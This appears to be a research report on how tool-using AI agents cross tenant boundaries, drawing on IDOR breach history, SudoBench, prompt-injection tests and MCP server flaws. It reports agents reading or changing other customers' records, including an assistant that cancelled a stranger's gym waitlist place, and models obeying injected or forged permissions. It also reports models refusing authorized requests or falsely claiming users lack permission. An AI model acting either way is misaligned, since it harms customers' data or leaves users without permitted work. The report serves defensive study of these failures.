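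All the known losses came from reading data, but that is a poor guide to how often callers can change other people's records. Breaches tend to become public because personal information leaked, and careful researchers avoid altering a stranger's account to prove that a flaw exists. In Kaur's bounty sample, changes to other people's records were nearly as common as reads.

In three cases, the organization had a warning at least five months before it closed the flaw, so late discovery by outsiders doesn't describe what the breaches had in common either. Each warning failed for a different reason. The Postal Service didn't answer the researcher who reported its flaw. First American's testers found the flaw months before Krebs wrote about it, but the company recorded the wrong severity. Optus found the same coding error on another of its sites and fixed it only there. McHire is the exception,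 with no known earlier warning and a fix in about a day. Better testing might have helped McHire, and it might have helped the Postal Service's auditors, but First American needed someone to act on a test that had already worked.

Callers could also reach far more data than they needed. One link or login could give access to tens or hundreds of millions of records, because the same faulty code served them all. This partly reflects the choice of cases, since a flaw that exposed a few hundred records wouldn't have made the news. In the McHire breach, keeping clients on separate instances limited the exposure. The missing check exposed applicants' data to other McDonald's restaurants, but Paradox ran a separate instance of its software for McDonald's and says the researchers' access didn't extend to its other clients.

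## What does this record predict about agents that choose identifiers?

In the breaches and bounty reports, a person chose which record to request and usually knew that it belonged to someone else. An agent generates the identifier as text, and it can be wrong without anyone intending it. Access depends on the same kinds of checks in both cases, so the history of web services gives some idea of where agents will fail. How much of that history applies to agents depends on who or what can put a wrong identifier into a call.

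### What needs protecting, and from whom

A threat model is a description of what a system should protect, which parts its designers trust, and what an adversary can do. The accounting service has to stop Ash and Birch from seeing or changing each other's invoices.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) trusts the software that runs the agent and the tools it calls, but not the language model. The adversary controls text the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, but can't alter code, tools or access rules. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) assume a stronger adversary, who fully controls which tools the model calls and with what arguments, and may also hold a valid login with limited rights. This adversary can't forge signed tokens or get into the database directly. A defence that works under this assumption works however badly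 the model behaves. But assuming the worst every time doesn't help predict how often crossings happen.

Ash's bookkeeper may just be careless, and so doesn't quite fit either adversary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) includes a careless user among the people who can cause a failure. The paper treats language models as unreliable, not malicious, and argues that a model's output should be one input to an authorization decision and never the decision itself.

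The model writes the identifier, but the credential on the request determines how much damage a wrong one can do. Baig and colleagues express this with a set $\mathcal{E}(p)$, which contains the tenants that principal $p$ may access. A conventional service accepts a request for tenant $t$'s data if $t$ is in that set. If the model can write any $t$, the records within its reach are

$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

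or all the records of all the tenants in the set. When the assistant uses Ash's own login, the set contains only Ash. When it uses a service credential, the set contains every customer. The equation assumes that the service's own check works. Without that check, either credential reaches everything.

The equation also leaves out the task. Suppose an accountant keeps the books of Ash and two other firms, and asks the assistant about Ash's invoices. If the assistant opens an invoice from one of the other two firms, it has gone beyond the task but hasn't made a boundary crossing, because the accountant has a right to that invoice. The out-of-scope reads that Baig and colleagues counted in their experiment were also all within the user's rights, because their test user had rights to three hotels and was working on one. The same calls would have been boundary crossings if the credential had covered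 hotels that the user had no right to see.

### Five sources of a wrong identifier

The user may supply the wrong identifier. Ash's bookkeeper might mistype a number, paste one from a misdirected email, or ask for Birch's invoice on purpose.

The model may also invent an identifier. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 72 ordinary questions about simulated factories and warehouses, such as which failures were most common at the bonding station. The tools accepted any text as an identifier, and in 31 cases (43%) the model made one up. For example, it asked for station "BOND-1" when the station's identifier in the database was "S4". Chethan reports that 27 of the invented identifiers returned nothing and four caused database errors, although the paper's results table seems to count the 27 empty results separately. In an earlier trial, the agent took an empty result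 to mean that the bonding station had no problems, when that station had the worst record on the line. Chethan cautions against applying the 43% to other models.

None of those invented identifiers reached someone else's record. Whether one would in the accounting service depends mostly on what fraction of possible identifiers belong to real records. Suppose the service numbers a million invoices consecutively and Ash owns 1,000 of them. A random wrong number in that range belongs to another firm about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the service uses random UUIDs, a common type of long identifier with about $5 \times 10^{36}$ possible values. Even with a billion invoices, an invented UUID chosen at random would match one with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-28}$. Invention is therefore a serious source of crossings when identifiers are consecutive, but a negligible one when they are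 random.

Similarly, a random identifier copied with one wrong character almost certainly matches nothing. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that some models could reliably copy 100 long numbers into a program but none copied 300 perfectly, though that is much harder than copying one invoice number. An agent is more likely to choose the wrong identifier from a list and copy it correctly, which random identifiers don't prevent.

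Agents also take identifiers from earlier tool results, as developers intend. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes an agent that looks up a user by name and then sends a message to the ID returned. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, accepts an argument as legitimate if it came from an earlier tool result. That is a reasonable way to check whether the agent invented an identifier, but not whether it was authorized to use it, because the earlier result may contain another tenant's identifier. Baig and colleagues found that such cross-tenant references are common in at least one hotel company's database. About two fifths of the links they audited between tables crossed from one tenant's data to another's at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows crossed tenants, leading to a shared registry where every record inspected had a name and telephone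 number. An agent could reach these records by following references in data it was allowed to read.

Injected text is the only source that always involves an attacker. In one of Baig and colleagues' tests, the agent read a guest note containing an instruction to fetch another hotel's data. Planting text doesn't automatically give the attacker the data. If an attacker's email causes Ash's assistant to open Birch's invoice, the invoice goes to Ash. The attacker needs a second step that sends it out, such as a call to an email tool. Surapani and colleagues treat that step as a separate threat. An attacker who wants to cancel or alter a record needs only the first call.

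Finally, the agent may try an identifier because that seems to advance its goal. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while trying to get its user into a class.

| Source of the identifier | Needs an attacker? | Does a long random identifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| User supplies it | No | With typing errors, but not with pasted identifiers |
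| Model invents or miscopies it | No | Yes, unless the model copies the wrong one from a list |
| Earlier tool result reveals it | No | No |
| Injected text supplies it | Yes | Only if the attacker doesn't know it |
| Agent tries it in pursuit of its goal | No | Only if the agent has to guess |

### Six predictions

The following predictions are inferences from the record of web services and from how agents work, not findings about deployed agents. Some are much better supported than others.

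| | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crossings happen at the one operation whose check developers left out, while related operations refuse. | Most crossings occur in services that check ownership nowhere. |
| 2 | Agents read other people's records more often than they change them, and people notice the reads less. | Agents' logs contain as many unauthorized changes as reads, or people detect both equally often. |
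| 3 | Some crossings have no attacker. | Investigators trace every crossing in a large sample to planted text or a user's bad intent. |
| 4 | With a service credential, one missing check exposes every tenant. | Where agents use service credentials, other controls usually confine the exposure to a few tenants. |
| 5 | Hard-to-guess identifiers protect less against agents than against people who guess. | Switching from consecutive to random identifiers nearly eliminates crossings by otherwise identical agents. |
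| 6 | More capable models do not remove the problem. | Without ownership checks, stronger models almost never cross in realistic work and still complete authorized requests. |

Among the large breaches, only Optus clearly fits the pattern of a single forgotten check, so they provide little support for expecting it. A better reason to expect it is the number of places where developers can forget a check. Baig and colleagues point out that if each tool has to filter each table by tenant, the number of filters grows with the number of tools times the number of tables. With 20 tools and 10 tables, there could be 200 filters. If developers forgot each one independently 0.5% of the time, they would leave one gap on average, and the chance of at least one gap would be about 63% ($1 - 0.995^{200}$). These omissions aren't really independent, though, because a team that never thought about ownership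 would leave out every check, as First American seems to have done with its document links.

The gap can also affect only part of an operation. In five of Kaur's 84 confirmed bounty cases, the failure depended on the record's state, such as archived or deleted, and the service would have refused the same request for a record in its normal state. Agents may be prone to finding such gaps by accident. If one tool refuses to return an invoice, an agent may try another tool that offers the same information.

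The expectation that reads outnumber changes is weakly supported. Reads only slightly outnumbered changes in Kaur's sample, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A better argument is that an agent typically looks up several records before it changes one, so it has more opportunities to read the wrong one. That argument applies only to the total number of crossings, and the rate per call could be the same for both. The balance may also be shifting toward changes, because Surapani and colleagues cite a study of 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software, which found that a growing share of the tools take actions.

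People probably notice unauthorized reads less often than unauthorized changes. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026) notes that object-level failures are hard to detect automatically because they depend on a business's data structures and the context of each request. That applies to both reads and changes, but a change can leave something for the owner to find, such as a missing booking. However, monitoring designed to catch large downloads is unlikely to detect a deletion, as Kaur points out. Even if there were fewer changes than reads, that wouldn't make changes a smaller problem. EVA-Bench gives its worst rating when an agent passes an invented value to a tool that changes data, even if the call succeeds.

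The web record can't provide much evidence of crossings without an attacker, because bug bounty researchers look for flaws deliberately. In a 2023 advisory, CISA and its partners described IDOR flaws as ones that enable "malicious actors" to reach or alter data. The prediction that crossings will happen without an attacker comes instead from the five sources, four of which don't need one. A single case is enough to satisfy it, and the gym booking may already be one. It would be more useful to know what share of crossings are accidental, but investigators would need logs that record each call and where its identifiers came from.

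The prediction about service credentials follows almost directly from the equation for reachable records, since with such a credential only the assistant's own software can keep Ash and Birch apart. Developers can't assume that this software does so. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a call's argument values are authorized and blocks the call if they aren't. Developers can add that check themselves, so the audit doesn't show how many deployed agents lack it.

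"Exposes every tenant" means that every tenant's records are within reach, not that anyone takes them all. Other controls can also limit that reach, as separate instances did at McHire. An experiment could isolate the credential's effect by removing the same check from two copies of an agent, one using the user's login and the other a service credential, while leaving the service's own ownership check in place. If the prediction is right, only the second copy will reach other tenants' records.

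Random identifiers protect against guessing, but agents usually read identifiers instead of guessing them. The links in Baig and colleagues' hotel database suggest that some of the identifiers agents read will belong to other tenants. Human attackers use leaked identifiers too. In six of Kaur's cases, one part of a service revealed an identifier that worked in another. But for agents, collecting identifiers and passing them on is part of their normal work.

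Developers also face pressure to abandon random identifiers. Anthropic found that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or with simple numbering that starts at zero, reduced its models' hallucinations in retrieval tasks. *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* (Bhayani, 2026) gives developers similar advice. The effect on security depends on what the short numbers refer to. If they number only the invoices Ash may see, as in the old indirect-reference design, a wrong digit can't open Birch's invoice, but it may open someone else's if the short number is the invoice's actual number in the database.

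The argument about more capable models rests on information that the models aren't given. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) audited four related open-source systems that connect language models to chat channels and tools: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. None of them gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user was allowed to do. IronClaw tracked the user for its own ownership checks but dropped the identifier before building the model's prompt. OpenClaw's developers say they designed it as a personal assistant with one trusted operator, so the audit may not represent multi-tenant commercial services.

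If an authorized and an unauthorized request look identical to the model, greater intelligence can't separate them. Suppose the model makes the requested call with probability $a$. Since its input is the same in both cases, so is $a$. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that it acts when it should and declines when it shouldn't is

$$a(1-a) \leq \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so no model can get both right more than 25% of the time. Real requests often contain clues, such as the firm's name on an invoice, and a capable model could use them, look up the owner or ask the user. How often agents have such clues is therefore an important part of the prediction.

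Better models seem to reduce some of the risk. Mellafe Zuvic reports that flagship models attempted an average of 19% of the unauthorized calls requested in injected text, compared with 60% for cheaper models. But a wrong invoice number may not look as suspicious as an instruction to pay a stranger. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents often recovered from choosing the wrong tool but tended to trust the result when an argument was wrong, and that larger models weren't correspondingly better at avoiding wrong values. Those models were much older, so this is weak evidence about current ones. More capable agents could also pose a greater risk when they try identifiers in pursuit of a goal, because they are better at discovering missing checks.

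### Where agents differ from attackers

Someone stealing data usually wants many records, and the flaws behind the large breaches let attackers reach millions. An agent that misreads an invoice number makes one wrong call and gets one invoice. The sizes of past breaches are therefore a poor guide to how many records an agent would expose by accident. But an accident can still be large if a single operation returns many records. If Ash's bookkeeper asks for all overdue invoices and the tool doesn't filter by tenant, one call could return every firm's overdue invoices.

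An attacker also knows whose data they have, but an agent's user may not. An agent may add Birch's invoice to Ash's total and report the sum without mentioning that the invoice was Birch's. Ash then has a wrong total and some of Birch's data, and neither firm has an obvious reason to investigate.

Unlike an attacker's script, an agent may refuse a request, which would make crossings rarer than the number of missing checks suggests. But a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognized whose record it was. Siu, Shi and colleagues found that models also decline many requests that the user is entitled to make. A fair test has to include authorized requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would appear perfectly safe.

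ASD warns that agents could find and exploit flaws in online services quickly and at scale. That would look much like an ordinary attack, but accidental access at scale would look different. If an assistant made ten million calls a month and one in 100,000 reached the wrong tenant, there would be about 100 such errors a month, scattered across unrelated users and mostly involving a single record each. A limit on how many records one account can request would catch few of them.

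Small experiments would miss these crossings too. If a test finds none in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, which is 1,000 times the rate in this example.

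## Do models notice that a record belongs to someone else?

Language models usually can't tell that a record is off limits unless the software around them supplies the user's permissions, and even then they make many mistakes. The best evidence is SudoBench, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues that compares how models respond to authorized and unauthorized versions of the same request. Models got both versions right in 5.8% of cases without information about permissions and in 49% with it. A small test in a fake online shop and a comparison of 27 models suggest that the errors occur because models react to how harmful a request looks, and a request for another customer's record often looks routine.

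### How SudoBench works

SudoBench is set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff and two clients, Meridian Health and Redwood Tree Capital. Only the Head of Strategy may open personnel files. The Head of Strategy and the Senior Engagement Manager may both open financial records and either client's files, while each of the four contractors may open one client's files. These boundaries are all between colleagues at one firm, so SudoBench doesn't test boundaries between separate tenants such as Ash and Birch.

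The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair have the same request, document, tool and target file. They differ in one fact supplied by the runtime (the software that runs the agent), which makes the action authorized in one scenario and unauthorized in the other. A model passes a pair only if it acts when authorized and declines when not. Its joint pass rate is the share of pairs it passes, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

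There are three groups of 45 pairs.

| Group | Where the request comes from | What differs between the halves |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The user | Whether the user has permission for the action |
| Source label | A document the agent reads for the user | Whether the author is a verified colleague or an unverified outsider |
| Scope check | A verified colleague's document | Whether the session's permissions cover the action |

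In one source-label pair, the user tells the agent to read a memo and complete its action items. The memo contains a request to send Meridian's client contact list to the Senior Engagement Manager. The agent should send the list if the runtime reports that the Head of Strategy wrote the memo, but not if it reports an unverified author from Meridian. Siu and colleagues assume that a verified colleague may give the agent work through a document. A company that let only the user give instructions would want the agent to decline in both cases.

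In April and May 2026, the researchers tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Newer models may do better. They ran every scenario on each model with four versions of the prompt: one with no authorization information, one that labelled each document with its author, one that listed the session's permissions, and one with both the labels and the list. The permission list was ordinary text in the prompt, and nothing enforced it. All the tools were simulated, so no call took effect.

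### Showing models the permissions

These are the results across all ten models, as percentages of pairs.

| What the model did | No context | Source labels | Permission list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted only when authorized (passed) | 5.8 | 20.1 | 45.9 | 49.3 |
| Acted both times | 55.2 | 43.0 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Acted neither time | 34.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 36.2 |
| Acted only when unauthorized | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

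Without context, the two halves of a pair look identical to the model, so it can get both right only by luck. The results fit this, since models got both halves right about as often as they got both wrong (5.8% and 4.7%). The 5.8% joint pass rate is far below the 25% ceiling for identical requests because models usually respond the same way to the same text.

Models carried out about 60% of the unauthorized requests without context and about 14% with both kinds of context. The 14% is an average over models that behaved very differently.

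| Model, with both kinds of context | Completed authorized requests | Passed the pair | Acted both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 64% | 7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 61% | 59% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 66% | 59% | 7% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 58% | 57% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57% | 56% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73% | 47% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 47% | 24% |
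| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 79% | 17% | 61% |

The last column is the first minus the second. Grok 4.20 accounts for nearly half of the pairs in which a model acted both times, and Grok, MiniMax and DeepSeek together account for more than 80%. The other seven models acted both times in only about 3% of pairs. So most of these models will respect a permission boundary if someone tells them where it is. They also failed at least 29% of the requests they should have carried out, so this result doesn't contradict the prediction that more capable models won't solve the problem.

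The prompt is a weak place to enforce permissions, however, because an attacker may be able to put false permissions there too. Siu and colleagues placed forged author labels or permission claims inside documents and found that models followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted false permission claims in 9 of 15 runs. Six models followed neither kind of forgery, but the forgeries were very simple, and with only 15 runs of each kind per model, the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

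The main results seem fairly robust. When five open-weight models were each run on the benchmark five times, a single run differed from the five-run average by 3 points on average. The gains from context also appeared in a second set of 45 pairs that take place in a fictional hospital. Some passes don't show that the model declined, because models sometimes said they had sent a message without calling the tool, and the scoring counted that as declining. When models had the relevant context, though, about 90% of their refusals referred to it.

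### The confused-deputy pairs

The confused-deputy pairs come closest to the invoice example, because the user asks for something directly and the only issue is whether they have a right to it. The joint pass rate was 4.9% without context and 51.8% with the permission list. Author labels alone raised it only to 6.0%, which makes sense because the labels identify the sender but not what the sender may do.

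The pair outcomes also show that the improvement came from models using the permission list to tell which requests to decline, not from a general reluctance to act. Models carried out 68% of unauthorized requests without the list and 19% with it. They completed 69% of authorized requests in both cases.

In some of these pairs, a contractor on one client's project asks for the other client's files. This is SudoBench's closest test of one tenant reaching another's data. Without context, models declined both halves in 10% of these pairs, compared with 45.5% of the pairs involving personnel files. Models apparently treated personnel files as a sensitive category, but not another client's files. This comparison uses about a dozen scenarios of each kind. In the other two groups, where the request comes from a document, models declined both halves about as often for client files as for personnel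 files.

The benchmark is easier than the invoice problem because the firm's folders have descriptive names and the model has a permission list to compare them with. It can see that a path contains "redwood" while the list mentions only Meridian. A permission such as "may read Ash's invoices" would be little help to Ash's assistant, which can't tell from the number 1042 whose invoice it is. The prompt would have to list all of Ash's invoice numbers, or the assistant would have to look up the owner.

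Siu and colleagues also score the confused-deputy pairs by which tool the model called, without checking which record it named, so a model that sends the wrong file in the authorized half of a pair still passes. The 51.8% measures how well models decide whether to act and may include cases where they acted on the wrong record.

### Failures on authorized requests

Siu and colleagues calculate that if ordinary software blocked every unauthorized call before it ran, joint pass would be 63% with both kinds of context, or 69% for the confused-deputy pairs alone. They didn't need to run the models again, because such a check doesn't affect the authorized half. The remaining 37% are authorized requests that the models didn't carry out, which an access check can't fix because it can only block calls.

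Once such a check is in place, showing permissions to the model makes little difference on average. Models completed 61% of authorized requests with no context and 63% with both kinds of context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, rising from 32% to 60%. It seems to have been more cautious when it wasn't shown the user's rights.

The blocking check can handle the confused-deputy and scope-check pairs by looking up the user's permissions. It is harder to build for the source-label pairs because it has to work out which document led the model to make the call, which is difficult to determine from the model's input. The 63% is therefore an upper limit.

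To find out why models failed authorized requests, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 500 of the failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, and didn't mention permissions. In 12%, it claimed that the user lacked a permission or that the author was unverified, contradicting the information the runtime had provided. A third had other causes, such as confusion about the task, and the last third were unclear, partly because the classifier received at most 250 characters of each response.

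Showing models the permission list changed why they failed more than how often they failed. Refusals based on sensitivity made up 27% of failures when prompts had only author labels and 18% when prompts also had the list, while false claims about permissions rose from 4% to 15% of failures. Some models evidently had the right information and misread it.

The benchmark's own design probably caused some of the failures. Every version of the prompt describes the personnel and finance folders as "restricted" and the client files as confidential, which may have made models more likely to refuse authorized users. The simulated tools also caused problems. When a model reasonably tried to open the contact list before sending it, the tool returned a placeholder or an error message, and some models then stopped trying. With both kinds of context, 15% of the failures came from reaching the five-turn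 limit. Excluding those runs raises the completion rate for authorized requests from 63% to 67%. Real agents with working tools might do better.

These failures matter for security as well as convenience. If the assistant won't open Ash's own invoices for Ash's bookkeeper, the company may loosen its instructions until the assistant complies. The assistant would then also be less cautious with Birch's records, which is a risk if they depend on that caution for protection. An ownership check in the accounting service would keep working regardless of the instructions.

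### What existing runtimes tell the model

The no-context version of SudoBench is realistic because it reproduces what the model receives in OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw, the four runtimes whose late April 2026 code Siu and colleagues audited.

OpenClaw checks whether a message's sender is its owner, but it uses the result only to keep certain tools from other people and doesn't pass it to the model. Someone reported this to the developers, who closed the issue as "not planned", consistent with OpenClaw's single-operator design. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and can limit which chats reach the agent, but it doesn't give the model any more information about the sender than OpenClaw does.

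SecLawAI comes closest to identifying the user. It puts a Telegram chat number and the sender's first name before each message. But the number identifies a chat rather than a person, and two users can have the same first name. Users can also change their first name in Telegram, so someone could fool a model that relied on it by entering a colleague's name.

In the four runtimes, the researchers found no check that compared a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted it. Apart from OpenClaw's owner-only tools and IronClaw's ownership checks on its own stored data, authorization depends on the model. A company adapting one of these runtimes to serve many customers would have to add the missing checks itself.

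### Refusing to cancel an order, then reading it

An agent can refuse one action on someone else's record but carry out a different action on it. In August 2026, Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* described a test by the developer of Verdict, an authorization package for agents built with the web framework Laravel. The developer built a fake shop, gave an agent tools for looking up and cancelling orders, and asked it to use both on another customer's order. The developer tested three models, each with and without an ownership guard on the tools.

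Without the guard, the frontier model refused every request to cancel another customer's order but completed every request to look it up. It also looked it up more consistently than a smaller open-weight model did. With the guard, none of the three models leaked another customer's data, and customers could still ask about their own orders.

The frontier model looked up a stranger's order but refused to cancel it. Ownership probably doesn't explain the difference, since the order belonged to the same person each time. More likely, the model refused because cancelling an order does visible damage, while looking one up is routine for a support agent. Similarly, in SudoBench, models were wary of personnel files but much less wary when a user asked for another client's files.

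A more charitable explanation is that looking up an order may be the only way for the model to find out who placed it. But the agent has then read a stranger's record, even if it withholds the details from the user. A careful model can avoid a wrongful cancellation by checking who owns the order first, but it can't avoid an unauthorized read this way, because the check itself involves reading the record.

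The test covered only three models, one invented shop and, according to Pixelworx, two kinds of request. Pixelworx gives no trial counts, though its link to the developer's write-up suggests that Claude Sonnet 5 read the order in 100 out of 100 attempts. That many attempts would show that the result is stable for that request, but not how the model would behave in another shop or with different wording. The developer also has an interest in showing that agents need a guard like Verdict. Pixelworx, which builds AI systems for clients, would need far more than three models to support its conclusion that better training didn't shrink the gap at all.

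Other evidence for the unguarded result is anecdotal. In the Laravel News tutorial *Ship AI with Laravel*, the presenter has a support agent use its lookup tool on another customer's order, and the agent returns that customer's data.

The result with the guard is less surprising because, according to the package's documentation, fissible's *verdict*, ordinary program code makes the decision and no model takes part. So the guarded half of the test mainly confirms that the code worked on the requests the developer tried.

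In *verdict-storefront*, a demonstration shop by the same developer, fissible, a model makes the opposite mistake about ownership. A customer called Alice searches for every order containing a particular desk lamp. Both Alice and another customer, Bruno, have ordered one, but the guard searches and returns only Alice's orders. In the recorded reply, the model tells Alice that her own order is Bruno's. No data leaked, but an agent that confuses owners this way could withhold a customer's own records or, without a guard, hand over someone else's. This single recorded case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

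### Requests that look dangerous

Models do better when an unauthorized request looks like an attack. Mellafe Zuvic tested 12 cheaper and 15 flagship models on text containing an injected instruction, presented as a step needed to finish the user's task. The average attempt rate was 60.3% for the cheaper models and 18.9% for the flagships. These were attempts in a sandbox rather than breaches, and in a deployed system a later check might have stopped some of them.

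Individual models varied a lot. Two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flagship, never did. Both groups included models with high rates, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for either group's average. Price is therefore only a rough guide to how a particular model will behave. The grouping is also based on Mellafe Zuvic's own judgement about which models suit high-volume work, and doesn't show which models companies use.

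The wording of the attack strongly affected some models. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude instruction with one that asked for the same dangerous action but made it sound like part of the task. The attempt rate rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large, and from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model. A model that was checking who was authorized to do what would have had no reason to respond differently, because the action was equally unauthorized in both versions.

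The exception was Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, which made fewer attempts when the Spanish version of the attack sounded like part of the task (4% instead of 24%). In English, its attempts rose from 32% to 52%, though that increase could be due to chance. Mellafe Zuvic warns that the model may have had trouble formatting tool calls, in which case some of its apparent restraint would be failure to write a working call. One author wrote all these scenarios, and each lasted a single turn, so they cover a narrow range of attacks.

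Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted none of the injected actions in the 27-model test. In SudoBench without context, it completed 72% of the authorized requests and presumably a similar share of the unauthorized ones, since they looked exactly the same. The results probably differ because an instruction to send money to an unfamiliar account looks suspicious to anyone, while a request to send a contact list to a colleague is wrong only if the sender lacks permission. A low score on a prompt injection test is therefore weak evidence that a model would decline to fetch Birch's invoice.

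*TRUSTFALL* (2026), a small test of four models in 30 scenarios, found a similar difference between price tiers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 30. The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 made harmful calls in five, including approving a $62,000 purchase order based on forged authority in a user's name field. But GPT-5.4 also failed two thirds of the authorized requests in SudoBench, so its refusals in *TRUSTFALL* may reflect general caution as much as an understanding of who was allowed to do what.

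### Wrong identifiers that nobody asked for

In all these tests, someone else tells the model which record to use. The user or a document names the file in SudoBench, the customer identifies the order in the fake shop, and the attacker specifies the action in the injection tests. The tests therefore measure whether models go along with a bad request, not how often an agent picks the wrong record by itself, as when Ash's assistant misreads 1041 as 1042.

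Chethan's test of invented identifiers and the study of long numbers copied into programs measure errors that nobody asked for. But their error rates can't be multiplied by SudoBench's 60% to estimate accidental crossings, because the 60% describes how models respond to someone else's request.

When an assistant misreads the invoice number, the resulting call looks harmless to it. Ash's bookkeeper asked for Ash's own invoice, the permission list covers it, and the assistant believes 1042 is the right number. The assistant is most likely to notice the mistake when the invoice arrives with Birch's name on it. It could then discard the invoice and try again, which would keep Birch's amount out of Ash's total, but it would already have read Birch's invoice.

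## Has this happened in deployed agent systems?

At least one agent appears to have changed a stranger's record in a working commercial service. In 2026, an assistant trying to get its user into a gym class reported that it had cancelled another customer's place on the waiting list. Developers have also disclosed missing authorization checks in software that supplies agents with tools, although the public records contain no reports of anyone exploiting them. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case of the simplest accident, in which an agent misreads an identifier and opens the wrong customer's record.

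### Missing checks in tool servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. If Ash's and Birch's assistants use the same MCP server, the server has to keep the two firms' data separate itself or pass each user's identity to a service that will.

Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from AI apps. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another, and it took the server offline the next day. If the bug was there from the launch, it went unnoticed for 34 days. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, project information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and gives Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. On 16 June Asana announced that engineers had fixed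 the bug and expected to restore the server the next day, according to status messages collected in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

Asana hasn't said whether the bug was a missing check. Its incident report gave no details of the coding error, according to Lyons, a journalist at The Register. Maheshwar (2025), in *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches*, calls it a logic flaw in access control, and Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* attributes it to a single line of code. Both explanations come from companies that sell security products, and Asana's report confirms neither.

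UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack caused the incident and quotes Asana's assurance that the exposure stayed within the MCP user's permissions. Asana's assurance is hard to interpret, because no outsider should have had permission to see another company's tasks. It probably means that each customer's data was at risk only where that customer's own MCP users could open it. There is no public information on whether anyone looked at another company's data.

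The record is much more specific for MCPHub, an open-source program for managing many MCP servers in one place. MCPHub is supposed to limit ordinary users to the servers they own. OSV's *MCPHub authenticated horizontal IDOR* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes the vulnerability CVE-2026-79750. MCPHub checked ownership when a user listed servers or edited their settings, but not when a user ran a tool. Any logged-in user could therefore run tools on someone else's server, even one that didn't appear in their own list. MITRE gives an example of the same mistake, in which a program relies on a list of the user's own invoices to restrict access.

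The flaw could do a lot of damage because an MCP server often holds its owner's credentials. Depending on the server's tools, another user could read files, send web requests from the host machine or use the owner's cloud accounts. The people who reported the flaw demonstrated the first two, and the files they could read included another user's secrets. The severity score in the record reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no unauthorized changes. That matches what they demonstrated but may understate the risk, because someone who can run another user's tools could also change data through any tool that allows it.

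According to its entry in GCVE's database, MetaMCP, another program that manages MCP servers, checked who owned the web address that received a request but not who owned the session identified in the request. The session identifier determined whose tools and credentials MetaMCP used, so a caller with a stranger's session identifier could run the stranger's private tools and extract data using the stranger's credentials.

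Session identifiers are normally hard to guess, but another part of MetaMCP disclosed the active ones to callers who hadn't logged in. The entry lists the flaw as critical. The same database lists a flaw in Kibana, a program for searching and displaying data, as moderate. That flaw let a logged-in user read or change another user's conversation with an AI assistant, but only if they knew a hard-to-guess identifier, and the entry mentions no leak. The two flaws differ in other ways, such as whether the attacker needs a login, but they illustrate how much protection a random identifier loses once the software reveals it.

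In Grackle, a program that runs agents on separate tasks, the developers added authorization checks tool by tool. GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026) reports that several tools that change data lacked a check that related tools made. No later step supplied the missing check, because the MCP server forwarded every request with a full-access key and the software behind it didn't check which agent had asked. A malicious agent, or one that followed injected text, could therefore interfere with tasks and sessions other than its own. Those tasks and sessions may often belong to the same person or company, so the advisory doesn't establish that one customer could reach another's data.

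| | What the software checked | What it didn't check | Fix | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | Not public | Not public | By 16 June 2025 | No outside attack, and no public word on what customers saw |
| MCPHub | Server's owner, for listing and editing | Server's owner, for running tools | Version 1.0.30 | None mentioned |
| MetaMCP | Owner of the web address | Owner of the session | None named for versions through 2.4.22 | None mentioned |
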